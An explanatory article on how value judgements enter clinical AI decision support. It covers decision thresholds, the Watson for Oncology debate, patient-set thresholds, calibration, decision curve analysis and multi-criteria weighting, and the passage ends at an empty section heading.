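# Transparency and user control of values in clinical AI decision support

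## How value judgements enter a clinical recommendation

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician or patient on the patient's diagnosis, tests or treatment. Some programs are equations a doctor could work out by hand, and others are large language models. All of them combine an estimate of what is likely to happen with a judgement about how much each outcome matters. That judgement may be hidden in the program or shown on screen, and in some systems the patient or clinician can change it.

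A 64-year-old man, for example, has a raised result on a prostate blood test. A prediction model estimates a 10% chance that he has a cancer needing treatment. A biopsy would largely settle whether he does, but it would cause discomfort and some bleeding, and carry a small risk of serious infection.

The 10% does not tell him whether to have one. Suppose he dreads a missed cancer and counts it as bad as 20 needless biopsies. Measured in needless biopsies, waiting then carries an expected harm of 0.10 × 20 = 2, and going ahead carries 0.90 × 1 = 0.9, so the software should recommend the biopsy. Now suppose instead that his brother spent two weeks in intensive care with an infection after the same procedure, and that he counts a missed cancer as only five times as bad as a needless biopsy. Waiting costs 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, going ahead still costs 0.9, and the software should recommend waiting and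 repeating the blood test. Nothing about his prostate has changed. (The probability at which the advice flips is the decision threshold.)

### The steps of a recommendation

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, trace the practice of separating probabilities from utilities to the medical decision analysts of the 1950s. Utilities are numbers for how good or bad an outcome is. A recommendation can then be divided into four steps: the input facts, the probabilities, the utilities and the resulting advice. What a user should control differs at each step.

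| Step | For the man above | What a user might see | What a user might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Age, blood test, family history | The entries the software used | A wrong or missing entry |
| Prediction | 10% chance of a cancer needing treatment | The percentage, and how often past predictions came true | Nothing, except by supplying new facts |
| Value judgement | A missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy | The ratio, or a plain statement of the goal | The ratio or the goal |
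| Advice | Biopsy now | The recommendation and the alternatives | Whether to follow it |

A value input, meaning anything a user enters to say what matters to the patient, belongs in the third row. A man who fears cancer should be able to move the advice towards a biopsy, but not raise the 10% to 30%, because his fear is not evidence about the state of his prostate.

Being able to see a value judgement is different from being able to change it. A screening programme might state in its invitation letter the level of risk at which it offers a scan, which makes the rule transparent but gives patients no control over it. A chatbot might give a patient some control by changing its advice when she types that she hates hospitals, without ever showing what it had assumed before.

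It is hard to put a number on how much a patient dreads an outcome, and Yu and colleagues describe several methods that decision analysts use. In the standard gamble, an interviewer offers a choice between living some years in poorer health for certain and a gamble with probability *p* of living those years in normal health and 1 − *p* of dying. The interviewer varies *p* until the person has no preference. If that happens at 0.9, the poorer state has a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1. In the time trade-off, the person says how much life they would give up for better health. Someone who would accept eight healthy years in place of ten impaired ones values the impaired state at 0.8. The answers shift with the wording of the question and the interviews take time, so analysts often use averages from population surveys, which may differ greatly from the particular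 patient's view.

### Decisions that turn on values

Some clinical decisions barely require value judgements. Yu and colleagues compare two short boys whose doctors are considering growth hormone. One is eight, below the 3rd percentile for height, with very low growth hormone on a stimulation test and a mutation in the growth hormone gene. Treating him is uncontroversial. The other is 14, has always been at about the 10th percentile, and has no known cause for his height, genetic or otherwise. His hormone level peaked at 8 on the test. American practice counts a peak above 10 as normal, while many other countries count anything above 7, so whether he has a deficiency depends on where he is tested, even before his own preferences are considered. He may think that even a possible two centimetres is worth two years of daily injections. His endocrinologist may weigh the rare adverse effects against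 a gain that will probably be slight, and the insurer may have its own view.

The older boy faces a preference-sensitive decision, meaning a choice between medically reasonable options that depends on what the patient values. The accepted ideal for such choices, at least in Western health services, is shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together using the medical evidence and the patient's values. The clinician explains that there is a choice, describes the options, and helps the patient weigh them. The two then decide or agree to postpone the decision. *Getting Obligations Right* (2020), an article on the ethics of shared decision-making, cites Elwyn and colleagues' view that clinicians should help people determine their own care without leaving them to do it alone.

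Accounts of the doctor-patient relationship differ on where the values in a decision come from. In the informative model, as *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes it, the doctor provides information and the patient provides values. In the interpretative model, the doctor helps the patient find out what those values are, and in the deliberative model, the doctor reasons with the patient about the choice. Software designers who have patients set their values with a slider are adopting the informative model, perhaps without realizing it. A slider works for patients who already know what they want, but patients who need a half-hour conversation to find out would be guessing where to set it.

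Shared decision-making rests on principlism, the approach to medical ethics based on autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. For the man with the raised blood test, beneficence favours finding a cancer early, while nonmaleficence counts against risking an avoidable infection. Justice is relevant if biopsy appointments are scarce. Principlism doesn't specify how much weight each principle gets, so anyone who programs a recommendation has to decide. Beauchamp and Childress, who developed principlism, define autonomy as self-rule, and *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology* quotes their two conditions for it: freedom from controlling interference by others, and freedom from limitations such as inadequate understanding. A hidden value judgement in a recommendation threatens the second condition even if nobody intends to control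 anyone.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Writers on clinical software use "autonomy" to mean at least three things. One is patient autonomy, the patient's right to decide about their own care, whether their reasons are good or bad.

Decision role is a patient's preference for deciding alone, sharing the decision or leaving it to the clinician. Clinicians can misjudge this preference. In interviews for *The perspectives of Iranian physicians and patients towards patient decision aids*, physicians said that patients had grown used to leaving decisions to them, while one patient said, "I like to choose." In the 2026 survey *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, one participant welcomed risk calculators but added, "in the end, I want to decide". The complaint of not being heard predates AI, and concerns about autonomy and patient-centredness came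 up more often in that survey when people wrote about doctors (11%) than about AI (6%).

A patient who tells the doctor to choose has exercised the right to decide and can take the decision back later. The doctor still needs to know the patient's values to choose well on the patient's behalf.

The third meaning of autonomy is how much a system may do without human confirmation. We can't infer from a system's autonomy level whose values it follows. A program that acts unprompted could in principle follow patients' wishes more closely than one that only prints suggestions.

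Physicians also have professional autonomy, but it is more conditional than patients' autonomy. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that patients may decide against all reason, whereas physicians have discretion only because it helps them serve the patient's health and well-being. If that is right, a clinician who adjusts a value setting needs a reason specific to the patient, rather than a personal preference.

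### Watson for Oncology

The debate about hidden values in treatment software began with Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold to hospitals to help doctors choose cancer treatments. The program extracted the patient's age, cancer type and stage, test results and other illnesses from the medical record, and the doctor checked and completed them. The program then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended), each with links to the literature and information on toxic effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

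McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objected that Watson ranked treatments by statistics on disease-free survival, and so pursued a single value, longer life, which no patient had chosen. One patient with a terminal illness may want more chemotherapy and another may want palliative care, but both would get the same list. McDougall also worried that, because nothing in the list showed that values were involved, doctors and patients might suppose the computer had simply found the right answer. Software with fixed, hidden values could bring back paternalism, the practice of acting for a patient's good against the patient's own wishes, which medicine had spent decades moving away from.

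McDougall argued that the patient's values should drive the ranking from the start, because a patient who can only react to a finished list has a smaller part in the decision. McDougall was answering the objection that Watson overrode nobody, since the doctor and patient could still discuss what mattered to the patient and choose an option from the amber section of the list.

McDougall wanted a value-flexible system, one whose recommendations can change to fit an individual patient's values. In value-sensitive design, an established method, designers study whom a technology affects and build in the values at stake, but the method's case studies mostly deal with values that a whole community shares. McDougall found a closer model in software for urban planning, whose designers chose not to favour any group's values in advance and let each group judge the alternatives by its own. McDougall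 left open how this would work in a clinic, including what the system should do when a patient's priorities change during an illness.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall the same year with three objections in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019). The first was that Watson is machine learning and should not be called AI. This distinction matters little here, because either could conceal a value judgement. The second was that McDougall had generalised from one version of one product. The third was that machine learning can handle a great diversity of patients and is better placed than overworked oncologists to take account of their wishes. Di Nucci defends the technology's potential but concedes McDougall's main demand, that personal values ought to count.

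The strongest objection concerns what hospitals delegate to the software. Di Nucci wrote that Watson gives evidence-based advice and the clinician then decides together with the patient. Respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision, not in preparing the advice. Doctors have always offered patients ranked options, so if ranking is a problem, it predates computers. Di Nucci also suggested that including the patient's point of view in the calculation might compromise the advice by making it opaque and "not purely medical".

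The prostate example shows where this goes wrong. A list of treatments with their survival rates and side effects can be almost purely medical, but a ranked list cannot, because someone has to decide how much survival counts against side effects. Di Nucci's argument therefore defends Watson's literature search but not its ranking. The worry about opacity is a better one. If a program combines the patient's values and the clinical evidence into one score, a doctor looking at a low-ranked treatment cannot tell whether the evidence is poor or the patient dislikes needles. Designers can address this by displaying the prediction and the value judgement separately, so the worry constrains how value-flexible systems should be built but is no argument against having them. In a rejoinder, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) denied having made an apocalyptic case and repeated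 that such systems carry opportunities as well as risks for shared decision-making.

### What drove the rankings

McDougall may have been too generous about how Watson's rankings came about. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a STAT investigation republished by Scientific American, found that a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering physicians had trained the program, and that its recommendations reflected their treatment preferences. They did not train it to base recommendations on how long patients had lived. STAT's reporters sat in on a session where three oncologists and five IBM engineers had to decide what Watson should recommend for patients whose bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation oncologist pointed out that no trial justified colouring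 some options green. The group assigned the colours anyway. Another trainer, Andrew Seidman, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the next best thing to randomised trials.

On this account, the hidden value was the judgement of one hospital's doctors, which combined their views on survival, side effects and much else. This strengthens McDougall's charge that the values are covert. It also makes the remedy harder, because a program that has learned certain doctors' preferences has no separate goal that could be replaced, as a program that maximises a stated goal does.

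Doctors in Taiwan often prescribe lower doses to limit side effects, and an official at one hospital there expected its oncologists to adjust Watson's advice accordingly. Oncologists at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped it.

STAT also reported that at a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no oncology specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, so the software came close to replacing their decision. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, it may have opened the decision to patients. Doctors there gave them a packet that Watson had prepared, with possible treatments and the relevant articles, and the doctor in charge said that patients could now research the options and even disagree. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) distinguishes supporting a decision from making one, but places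 the possible uses of Watson on a continuum from very little say to full control.

### Value-congruence as a test

Most published studies of Watson measured concordance, the share of cases in which the program and a panel of doctors agreed. Di Nucci and colleagues quote an Indian study with agreement of 96.4% for lung cancer, 92.7% for rectal cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer, and a Thai study with 83% overall. They add that a case counted as concordant if the doctors' choice appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber lists, a forgiving standard. Concordance is also the wrong measure for the question of values, because the doctors and the program can agree perfectly while both overlook what the patient wants.

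In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) split the dispute over Watson's effect on autonomy in two, using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of rational autonomy. How Watson *presents* its results may affect decisional autonomy, which is roughly a person's ability to reach a choice based on sound beliefs and their own values. How Watson *produces* its results may affect practical autonomy, the ability to act on such a choice. A green label that makes a treatment look like the only sensible one would be a presentation problem. A program that never generates palliative care as an option would have a production problem, and redesigning the screen would not fix it.

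One proposed test is value-congruence, which comes from research on patient decision aids. These are leaflets, videos or programs that explain a choice, and one of their standard aims, according to *Autonomy Challenges in Epigenetic Risk-Stratified Cancer Screening*, is to help people make choices congruent with their own values. To test a program like Watson, researchers would ask patients what matters to them, record what they choose, and see whether the two match more often with the software than without it. Patients would need to state their values before seeing a ranked list, because the list could otherwise shape both their values and their choice, making the software look better than it is. The measure would also wrongly count it as a failure when a patient changes her mind for good reasons after learning more about the options. Even so, unlike concordance, it is based on the patient's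 own values.

By then Watson for Oncology was being phased out, and the problems reporters described had more to do with its performance than with patients' values. The Register (2019) wrote that the software had given incorrect and unsafe recommendations during testing. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, reported that IBM had shelved it. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and products of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners (AuntMinnie, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The business is now called Merative.

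### Values in data, design and use

The value judgement in Watson's ranking was conspicuous, but Yu and colleagues show that values also enter much earlier, and in much simpler tools. Their example is the equation for estimated glomerular filtration rate, which estimates kidney function from a blood test. Values entered through the data, because most of the original study groups consisted of Black and White participants and nobody knew how well the equation worked for others. They entered through the design, when its makers chose to optimise accuracy and decided how much error to accept. They enter through use, when doctors apply cut-offs to the result to decide who qualifies for a kidney transplant and who needs a lower drug dose.

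Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting estimates of kidney function according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment brought estimates closer to direct measurements, but it could also delay a Black patient's eligibility for a transplant. Major hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, and a national task force later recommended a new equation, refitted without race, that balanced performance against equity. The race term had always been visible in the published formula, but individual patients could do nothing about it.

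The episode also shows that the table of steps is too simple, because people had built value judgements into the prediction itself (the second row), where a patient's value input has no effect. If the man with the raised blood test sets his own ratio of harms, he controls only that judgement, and other people have already made the rest.

Value judgements enter large language models at more points, and these points are harder to inspect. Developers choose the text from which the model learns and what to remove from it. They then pay people to write example answers and rank the model's outputs, and train the model further on those rankings. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this work for InstructGPT, after screening them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Yu and colleagues argue that, with so few people involved, asking which values a model contains means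 asking whose values they are. A hospital or vendor that builds the model into a larger product adds choices of its own.

Value judgements enter last through the user's instructions. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of the 14-year-old boy three times, instructing it to answer in turn as the treating physician, the insurance company and the boy's parents. They consider this tunability desirable, and it does give users a kind of control that Watson's users never had. But whoever writes the instructions has that control, and if the insurer writes them, the family reading the answer may have no way of knowing.

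## Setting a decision threshold from a patient's view of errors

The decision threshold is probably the simplest value judgement that a system can hand over to a patient, because it is a single number. For the man with the raised prostate blood test, treating a missed cancer as being as bad as 20 needless biopsies put the threshold at about 5%, and treating it as being as bad as five put it at about 17%. His predicted risk fell between the two.

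### The threshold rule

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the rule behind those figures in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. The patient is either sick or healthy, and the doctor either acts or does not, so there are four possible outcomes, each with its own utility. *B*, the net benefit, is the utility of acting on a sick patient minus the utility of leaving that patient alone. *H*, the net harm, is the utility of leaving a healthy patient alone minus the utility of acting on one.

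If the probability of disease is *p*, acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*. Acting has the higher expected value when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so patients only have to say how many needless biopsies would be as bad as one missed cancer. They do not have to place every outcome on a scale from death to perfect health.

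Suppose Anna and Beth each have a suspicious mammogram, and a model gives each a 30% chance of cancer. Anna thinks a missed cancer is nine times worse than a needless biopsy, so her threshold for having a biopsy is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Beth thinks a needless biopsy is nine times worse than a missed cancer, so her threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. The software should therefore advise Anna to have the biopsy and Beth to wait. Among 100 women with the same result, 30 have cancer and 70 do not. By Anna's weights, the total harm is 30 × 9 = 270 if none of them has a biopsy and 70 if they all do. By Beth's weights, it is 30 if none does and 70 × 9 = 630 if they all do.

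| One missed cancer is as bad as | Decision threshold | Advice at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 49 needless biopsies | 2% | Biopsy |
| 19 needless biopsies | 5% | Biopsy |
| 9 needless biopsies (Anna) | 10% | Biopsy |
| 4 needless biopsies | 20% | Biopsy |
| 1 needless biopsy | 50% | Wait |
| One-ninth of a needless biopsy (Beth) | 90% | Wait |

A designer can also ask for the threshold and calculate the ratio from it. If a man would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk but not at a lower one, by the reasoning in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as a needless biopsy. Or the designer can ask how many biopsies a doctor would be willing to do to find one cancer. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, translate an answer of ten into a threshold of 10%, because nine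 of the ten biopsies would be needless. The wording on the screen has to be exact, because a patient who enters "2" has a threshold of 50% if the question was about biopsies per cancer found, and 33% if it was about how many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy.

*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* derives the threshold from two regret ratings between 0 and 100, one for failing to give a necessary treatment and one for giving an unnecessary one. Ratings of 90 and 10 would produce Anna's 10% threshold. In the paper's worked example, about prostate biopsy, two hypothetical physicians give the ratings rather than a patient.

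*H* and *B* also depend on medical facts. Vickers and his co-authors imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. Someone who thinks the two events equally bad should take the drug if their risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% the drug prevents as many events as it causes. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%, though the person's values had not changed. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for those values, which would raise the threshold back to 10% for someone who considers the side effect twice as bad as the heart attack. They also warn against using the original formula when the "disease" is a future event that treatment is meant to prevent, because the formula would count the event twice, as a probability and as a harm.

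A patient who sets a threshold needs to know how much difference early treatment makes. A threshold saved in the medical record can go out of date when a better treatment becomes available.

The rule has other limits. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi look back at the 1975 article and list its assumptions, including that the patient has at most one illness and that an effective, well-defined treatment exists. They also observe that people have a poor grasp of probabilities, and that the approach has won acceptance more easily for populations than for individuals. Doctors can also often order another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers this case with one threshold for starting to test and a higher one for treating without testing. Patients would then need to set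 two numbers, and decisions with more than two outcomes at stake need a set of weights.

### Whether anyone has a 90% threshold

Beth's ratio is hard to believe, because it means she would still wait at an 85% risk of cancer. Applied to 100 women at that risk, it would leave 85 cancers undiagnosed to spare 15 women a needle biopsy. Yet Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news article about research discussed below, suggests that an algorithm might use a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient averse to treatment. Its example of current software uses a threshold of 80%, at which a missed cancer counts only a quarter as much as a needless follow-up.

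Radiologists generally recommend a breast biopsy once the chance of cancer reaches about 2%, which implies that a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy. In *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?*, Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz (2012) tested that convention with a decision model based on 48,744 mammograms. They looked for the threshold that gave women the most quality-adjusted life years, meaning years of life marked down for time in poor health. They treated a biopsy as equivalent to losing two weeks of life at age 40, rising steadily to four weeks at age 100. The best threshold was 2% for women between 42 and 75, 1% for younger women and 3% to 5% for older ones. It rose when the researchers assumed that a biopsy was more unpleasant, as it should for a patient who dreads the procedure, but in the main analysis it never went above 5%.

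When researchers ask patients directly, the answers tend to be even further from Beth's. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between a standard CT scan of the bowel and an imaginary, more sensitive one. The sensitive scan would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people but also raise more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms for the one extra cancer, while the median patient accepted 4,250, the most the study offered.

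Those numbers are hard to take literally. Boone's team told patients that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel about once in 500 procedures, so 4,250 of them would cause eight or nine perforations. The ratio also implies a threshold of about 0.02%, well below the 0.2% risk that the study assumed for an average person. Anyone who really held that view should skip the scan and go straight to a colonoscopy. About a third of the participants who at first refused any trade-off changed their minds after seeing slides that restated the harms, and how far to trust such answers is a separate question. Still, the participants clearly considered a missed diagnosis worse than a false alarm, which is the opposite of Beth's view.

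A minority of people do lean towards her view. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) had 1,018 UK adults choose repeatedly between two imaginary screening programmes and no screening. About two-thirds fell into a group that, according to the fitted model, would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths. Roughly a quarter weighed benefits against harms. The remaining 8% to 10% would probably turn down programmes with the same benefits and harms as the UK's current ones. But someone who declines screening when the chance of having cancer is small may still want a biopsy if the chance turns out to be 30%. Most participants also said the task was difficult.

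Researchers disagree about how high a reasonable threshold can go. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a risk above 20% before a biopsy. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, which evaluates a model combining MRI findings with the prostate blood test, covers thresholds up to 30% and suggests higher ones for patients who are keen to avoid a biopsy or have a limited life expectancy. Compared with a fixed cut-off on the blood test adjusted for prostate size, using the model at a threshold of 25% avoided 44 biopsies without missing any more significant cancers. At 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six more. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% therefore spared about 21 more men a biopsy, six of whom had a significant cancer. On those figures, the increase makes sense only for a man who thinks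 a missed cancer is no worse than about two and a half needless biopsies.

A ceiling of 20% seems too strict for a frail man whom treatment would hardly help. For him *B* is small, and as *B* approaches zero the threshold approaches 100%. A small *B* is also the most likely explanation for a patient like Beth, who may not mind the needle much but would refuse surgery and chemotherapy whatever the biopsy found. If so, a biopsy is no use to her at any probability, and a system that computes a threshold of 90% should prompt the doctor to ask whether she wants treatment. A threshold of 90% could be ordinary for a different action, such as removing an organ based on a scan, so any control for setting the threshold has to specify which action it applies to.

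### Three ways to build in a threshold

The philosopher Jonathan Birch and three co-authors, including the ethicist Kathleen Creel, made the best-known case for personal thresholds in a commentary in Nature Medicine in 2022. They considered software that estimates the probability of cancer from a scan, and compared three designs:

- **Fixed threshold.** The developer sets one threshold for everyone, and the software may show only its recommendation.
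- **Computed threshold.** The software works out a threshold from the patient's answers to questions about risk and outcomes, and bases its recommendation on that.
- **Displayed probability.** The software gives the doctor the probability, and the doctor and patient settle the threshold between them.

Their argument against the fixed threshold resembles McDougall's objection to Watson. Patients reasonably differ about how to weigh the two kinds of error, so a programmer who picks a single number overrides many of them. The fixed design is simple and treats everyone alike, but equal treatment is a weaker defence when patients want different things.

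The commentary proposes asking patients about their preferences in a questionnaire at or before the screening visit, much as financial advisers do to gauge a client's appetite for risk. It would cover false alarms, missed cancers, overtreatment and the value of extra years of life in better or worse health. In one sample item, patients say whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancer. Patients could override their usual profile on a particular occasion, and the software would need a sensible default for those who have no preference or prefer not to say.

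The hard step is turning the answers into a number. A patient who answers "strongly agree" might think a missed cancer is five times as bad as a needless operation, which gives a threshold of about 17%, or fifty times as bad, which gives about 2%. The questionnaire also mixes how bad an outcome would be with how the person feels about taking chances. The rule *H* / (*H* + *B*) accounts only for how bad the outcomes are, since it assumes that people care about average results. The commentary suggests a utility measure that includes risk tolerance, but leaves the details to further research. Patients would also need some teaching, because many have never heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

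*Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021) reports what members of groups affiliated with three American universities thought of these designs. Most were comfortable with AI only if a human also read the scan. Most also disliked the idea that a person or an algorithm might hide uncertainty from them, or manage it without considering their values. People who join advocacy groups are probably more engaged than the average patient, although a large Dutch survey of the general population also found little support for AI reading mammograms alone.

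Stanford HAI reported that patient focus groups rejected the fixed and computed thresholds because they left the doctor out, and that the authors therefore recommended displaying the probability. The commentary itself also endorses the computed threshold, as long as a clinician reads the scan and can overturn the recommendation. It objects to showing the probability to a doctor who knows nothing about the patient's values, since the patient then has no more influence than before.

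So patients rejected a decision made without a doctor, which is different from a threshold calculated from their answers. Calculating the threshold leaves a record that others can check and keeps the doctor's own attitude to risk out of it. The professionals in Boone's study would have tolerated less than a third as many false alarms as the patients, and Vickers and his co-authors note that some doctors are quicker to intervene than others. A doctor who sets the threshold mentally during a short appointment may well apply their own instead of the patient's. However, some clinicians will be unwilling or unprepared to use a patient's profile, according to the commentary.

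Showing the probability is better for patients who need a conversation to discover what they want, and it lets the doctor notice an answer that makes no sense, such as Beth's. The software could also combine the designs by showing the probability next to the computed threshold and the answers that produced it, so that the doctor could question any of them.

No known trial or deployed tool from 2025 or 2026 has let patients set the threshold of a diagnostic model. Studies such as the one of the prostate MRI model compare several thresholds that researchers chose. This shows the downsides of each threshold, but not whether patients can pick the right one.

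### Why personal thresholds need calibrated probabilities

All of this assumes that the predicted probability is right. Suppose that Anna's threshold is 10% and her true risk is 8%, but the model shows 30%. The software recommends a biopsy even though her true risk is below her threshold. Among 100 women like her, eight have cancer. Anna considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so by her count biopsying none of them does 8 × 9 = 72 units of harm and biopsying all of them does 92. She has set her threshold correctly and still gets the wrong advice, and she could not tell this from the screen. Showing the probability to her doctor would not help, because the doctor would see the same 30%.

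The remedy is calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Developers most often report a different property, the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Vickers and colleagues show the difference by dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk now receives an estimate of 4% and decides against a biopsy.

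A model has to be better calibrated when patients choose their own thresholds than when the threshold is fixed. With a single threshold, a developer can use past cases to adjust it until the software recalls about the right patients, even if the scores are not true probabilities. If patients can choose any threshold between 2% and 30%, the probabilities have to be accurate over that whole range. They also have to be accurate for different groups of patients, since a model can be right on average while overestimating the risk for one group and underestimating it for another.

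When the training data are limited or unrepresentative, the Nature Medicine commentary recommends showing a range of probabilities. For Anna, a range of 15% to 40% would give a clear recommendation, because all of it lies above her threshold. If the range were 5% to 25%, it would include values on both sides of her threshold, and the software should state that it has no clear recommendation for her.

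### Testing a model across thresholds

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, measures whether a model would do patients any good at each threshold they might hold. The analyst picks a threshold *t*, applies the model to patients whose diagnosis is already known, and counts the true positives (sick patients it would send for a biopsy) and the false positives (healthy ones it would send). The score is the net benefit:

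net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of patients. The last factor converts false alarms into missed cancers at the exchange rate that the threshold implies. At 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found. The analyst repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and compares the model with two simple policies, a biopsy for everyone and a biopsy for no one.

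Vickers and his co-authors describe a hypothetical test for men with a raised prostate blood test, 10% of whom have a high-grade cancer. It detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Per 100 men, it finds four cancers and causes nine needless biopsies, while a biopsy for everyone finds all ten cancers and causes 90 needless biopsies. The formula then gives these net benefits, in cancers found per 100 men:

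| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Use the test | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | −12.5 | 1.8 | 0 |

Men with a threshold of 10% or 20% do best with the test. A man with a threshold of 5% does better to go straight to a biopsy, because the test misses more cancers than he would accept.

Unlike the AUC, net benefit falls when a model is badly calibrated. Vickers and his co-authors cite a real prostate model that underestimated the risk of cancer and did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk. The method does not identify the best threshold, and they call the belief that it does a fundamental misunderstanding. Researchers should first agree on a range of reasonable thresholds, then evaluate the model within it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* follows this order.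 It plots results at thresholds from 5% to 95% for a model that reads breast cell samples, but bases its conclusions only on those up to 30%.

If a model performs best across the whole reasonable range of thresholds, doctors can use it without first knowing each patient's threshold, though they still need one to turn the model's probability into a decision. If it performs best over only part of the range, the makers of an adjustable system should build that limit into the control. The prediction model in Vickers's guide is better than performing a biopsy on every man only at thresholds above 2% or 3%. If a man enters 1%, the software should show that he would do better to ignore the model and have the biopsy.

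## Weighting several goals of treatment against each other

A decision threshold is enough when a patient is balancing two kinds of error, such as a missed cancer and a needless biopsy, but choosing a treatment often involves more than two outcomes. One drug may extend life, while another causes less fatigue and requires fewer hospital visits. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for such choices. In the form most common in healthcare, the software scores each option on every goal, weights the scores by how much each goal matters to the patient, and adds them up.

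### From scores and weights to a ranking

The analysis has six steps:

1. List the options, including no treatment if that is reasonable.
2. Choose the criteria, meaning the goals on which to compare the options.
3. Use clinical evidence to score each option on each criterion, here from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).
4. Ask the patient for a weight for each criterion, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
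5. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.
6. Show the options ranked by their totals.

The formula for an option's total is

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where *s*₁ is the option's score on the first criterion, *w*₁ is the weight of that criterion, and *n* is the number of criteria. The scores are predictions and the weights are value inputs, so in general the patient sets only the weights.

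Suppose Carla is choosing between two cancer treatments and cares about survival, quality of life and a low burden of treatment. She gives some of the weight to survival and splits the rest 2:1 between quality of life and low burden. If survival gets 0.7, quality of life gets 0.2 and low burden gets 0.1. Option A scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 on these goals, so its total is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.67.

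| | Survival | Quality of life | Low burden | Total with 0.7 on survival | Total with 0.5 on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | **0.67** | 0.58 |
| Option B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.60 | **0.67** |

If *w* is the weight on survival, A's total is 0.8*w* + 0.367(1 − *w*) and B's is 0.5*w* + 0.833(1 − *w*). The totals are equal when *w* is about 0.61, which is where the ranking changes between the two settings.

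### Showing the flip point

An interface should show Carla the flip point, because few people can tell whether survival should get 58% or 64% of the weight. If she has set the slider at 0.9, she doesn't need to worry about its exact position. If she has set it at 0.62, the options are nearly tied, and she might do better to talk to her doctor about something the criteria leave out. Without the flip point, she would see "Option A" ranked first in both cases.

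The flip point also depends on the evidence. If A's survival score were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the ranking would flip at a weight of 0.70, so a patient with a weight of 0.65 would get different advice even though her priorities had not changed.

Patients who see the flip point could adjust their weights to get the answer they already wanted. In *A multi-criterial support tool for the multimorbidity decision in general practice*, Rajput, Kaltoft and Dowie (2019) describe software for patients with several illnesses. They advise closing the panel of totals while the patient adjusts the weights, to prevent "gaming". But a patient who dislikes the result may have realized that her first weights were wrong. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the flip point only after she has entered her weights, and to record any later changes.

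### The Annalisa tools

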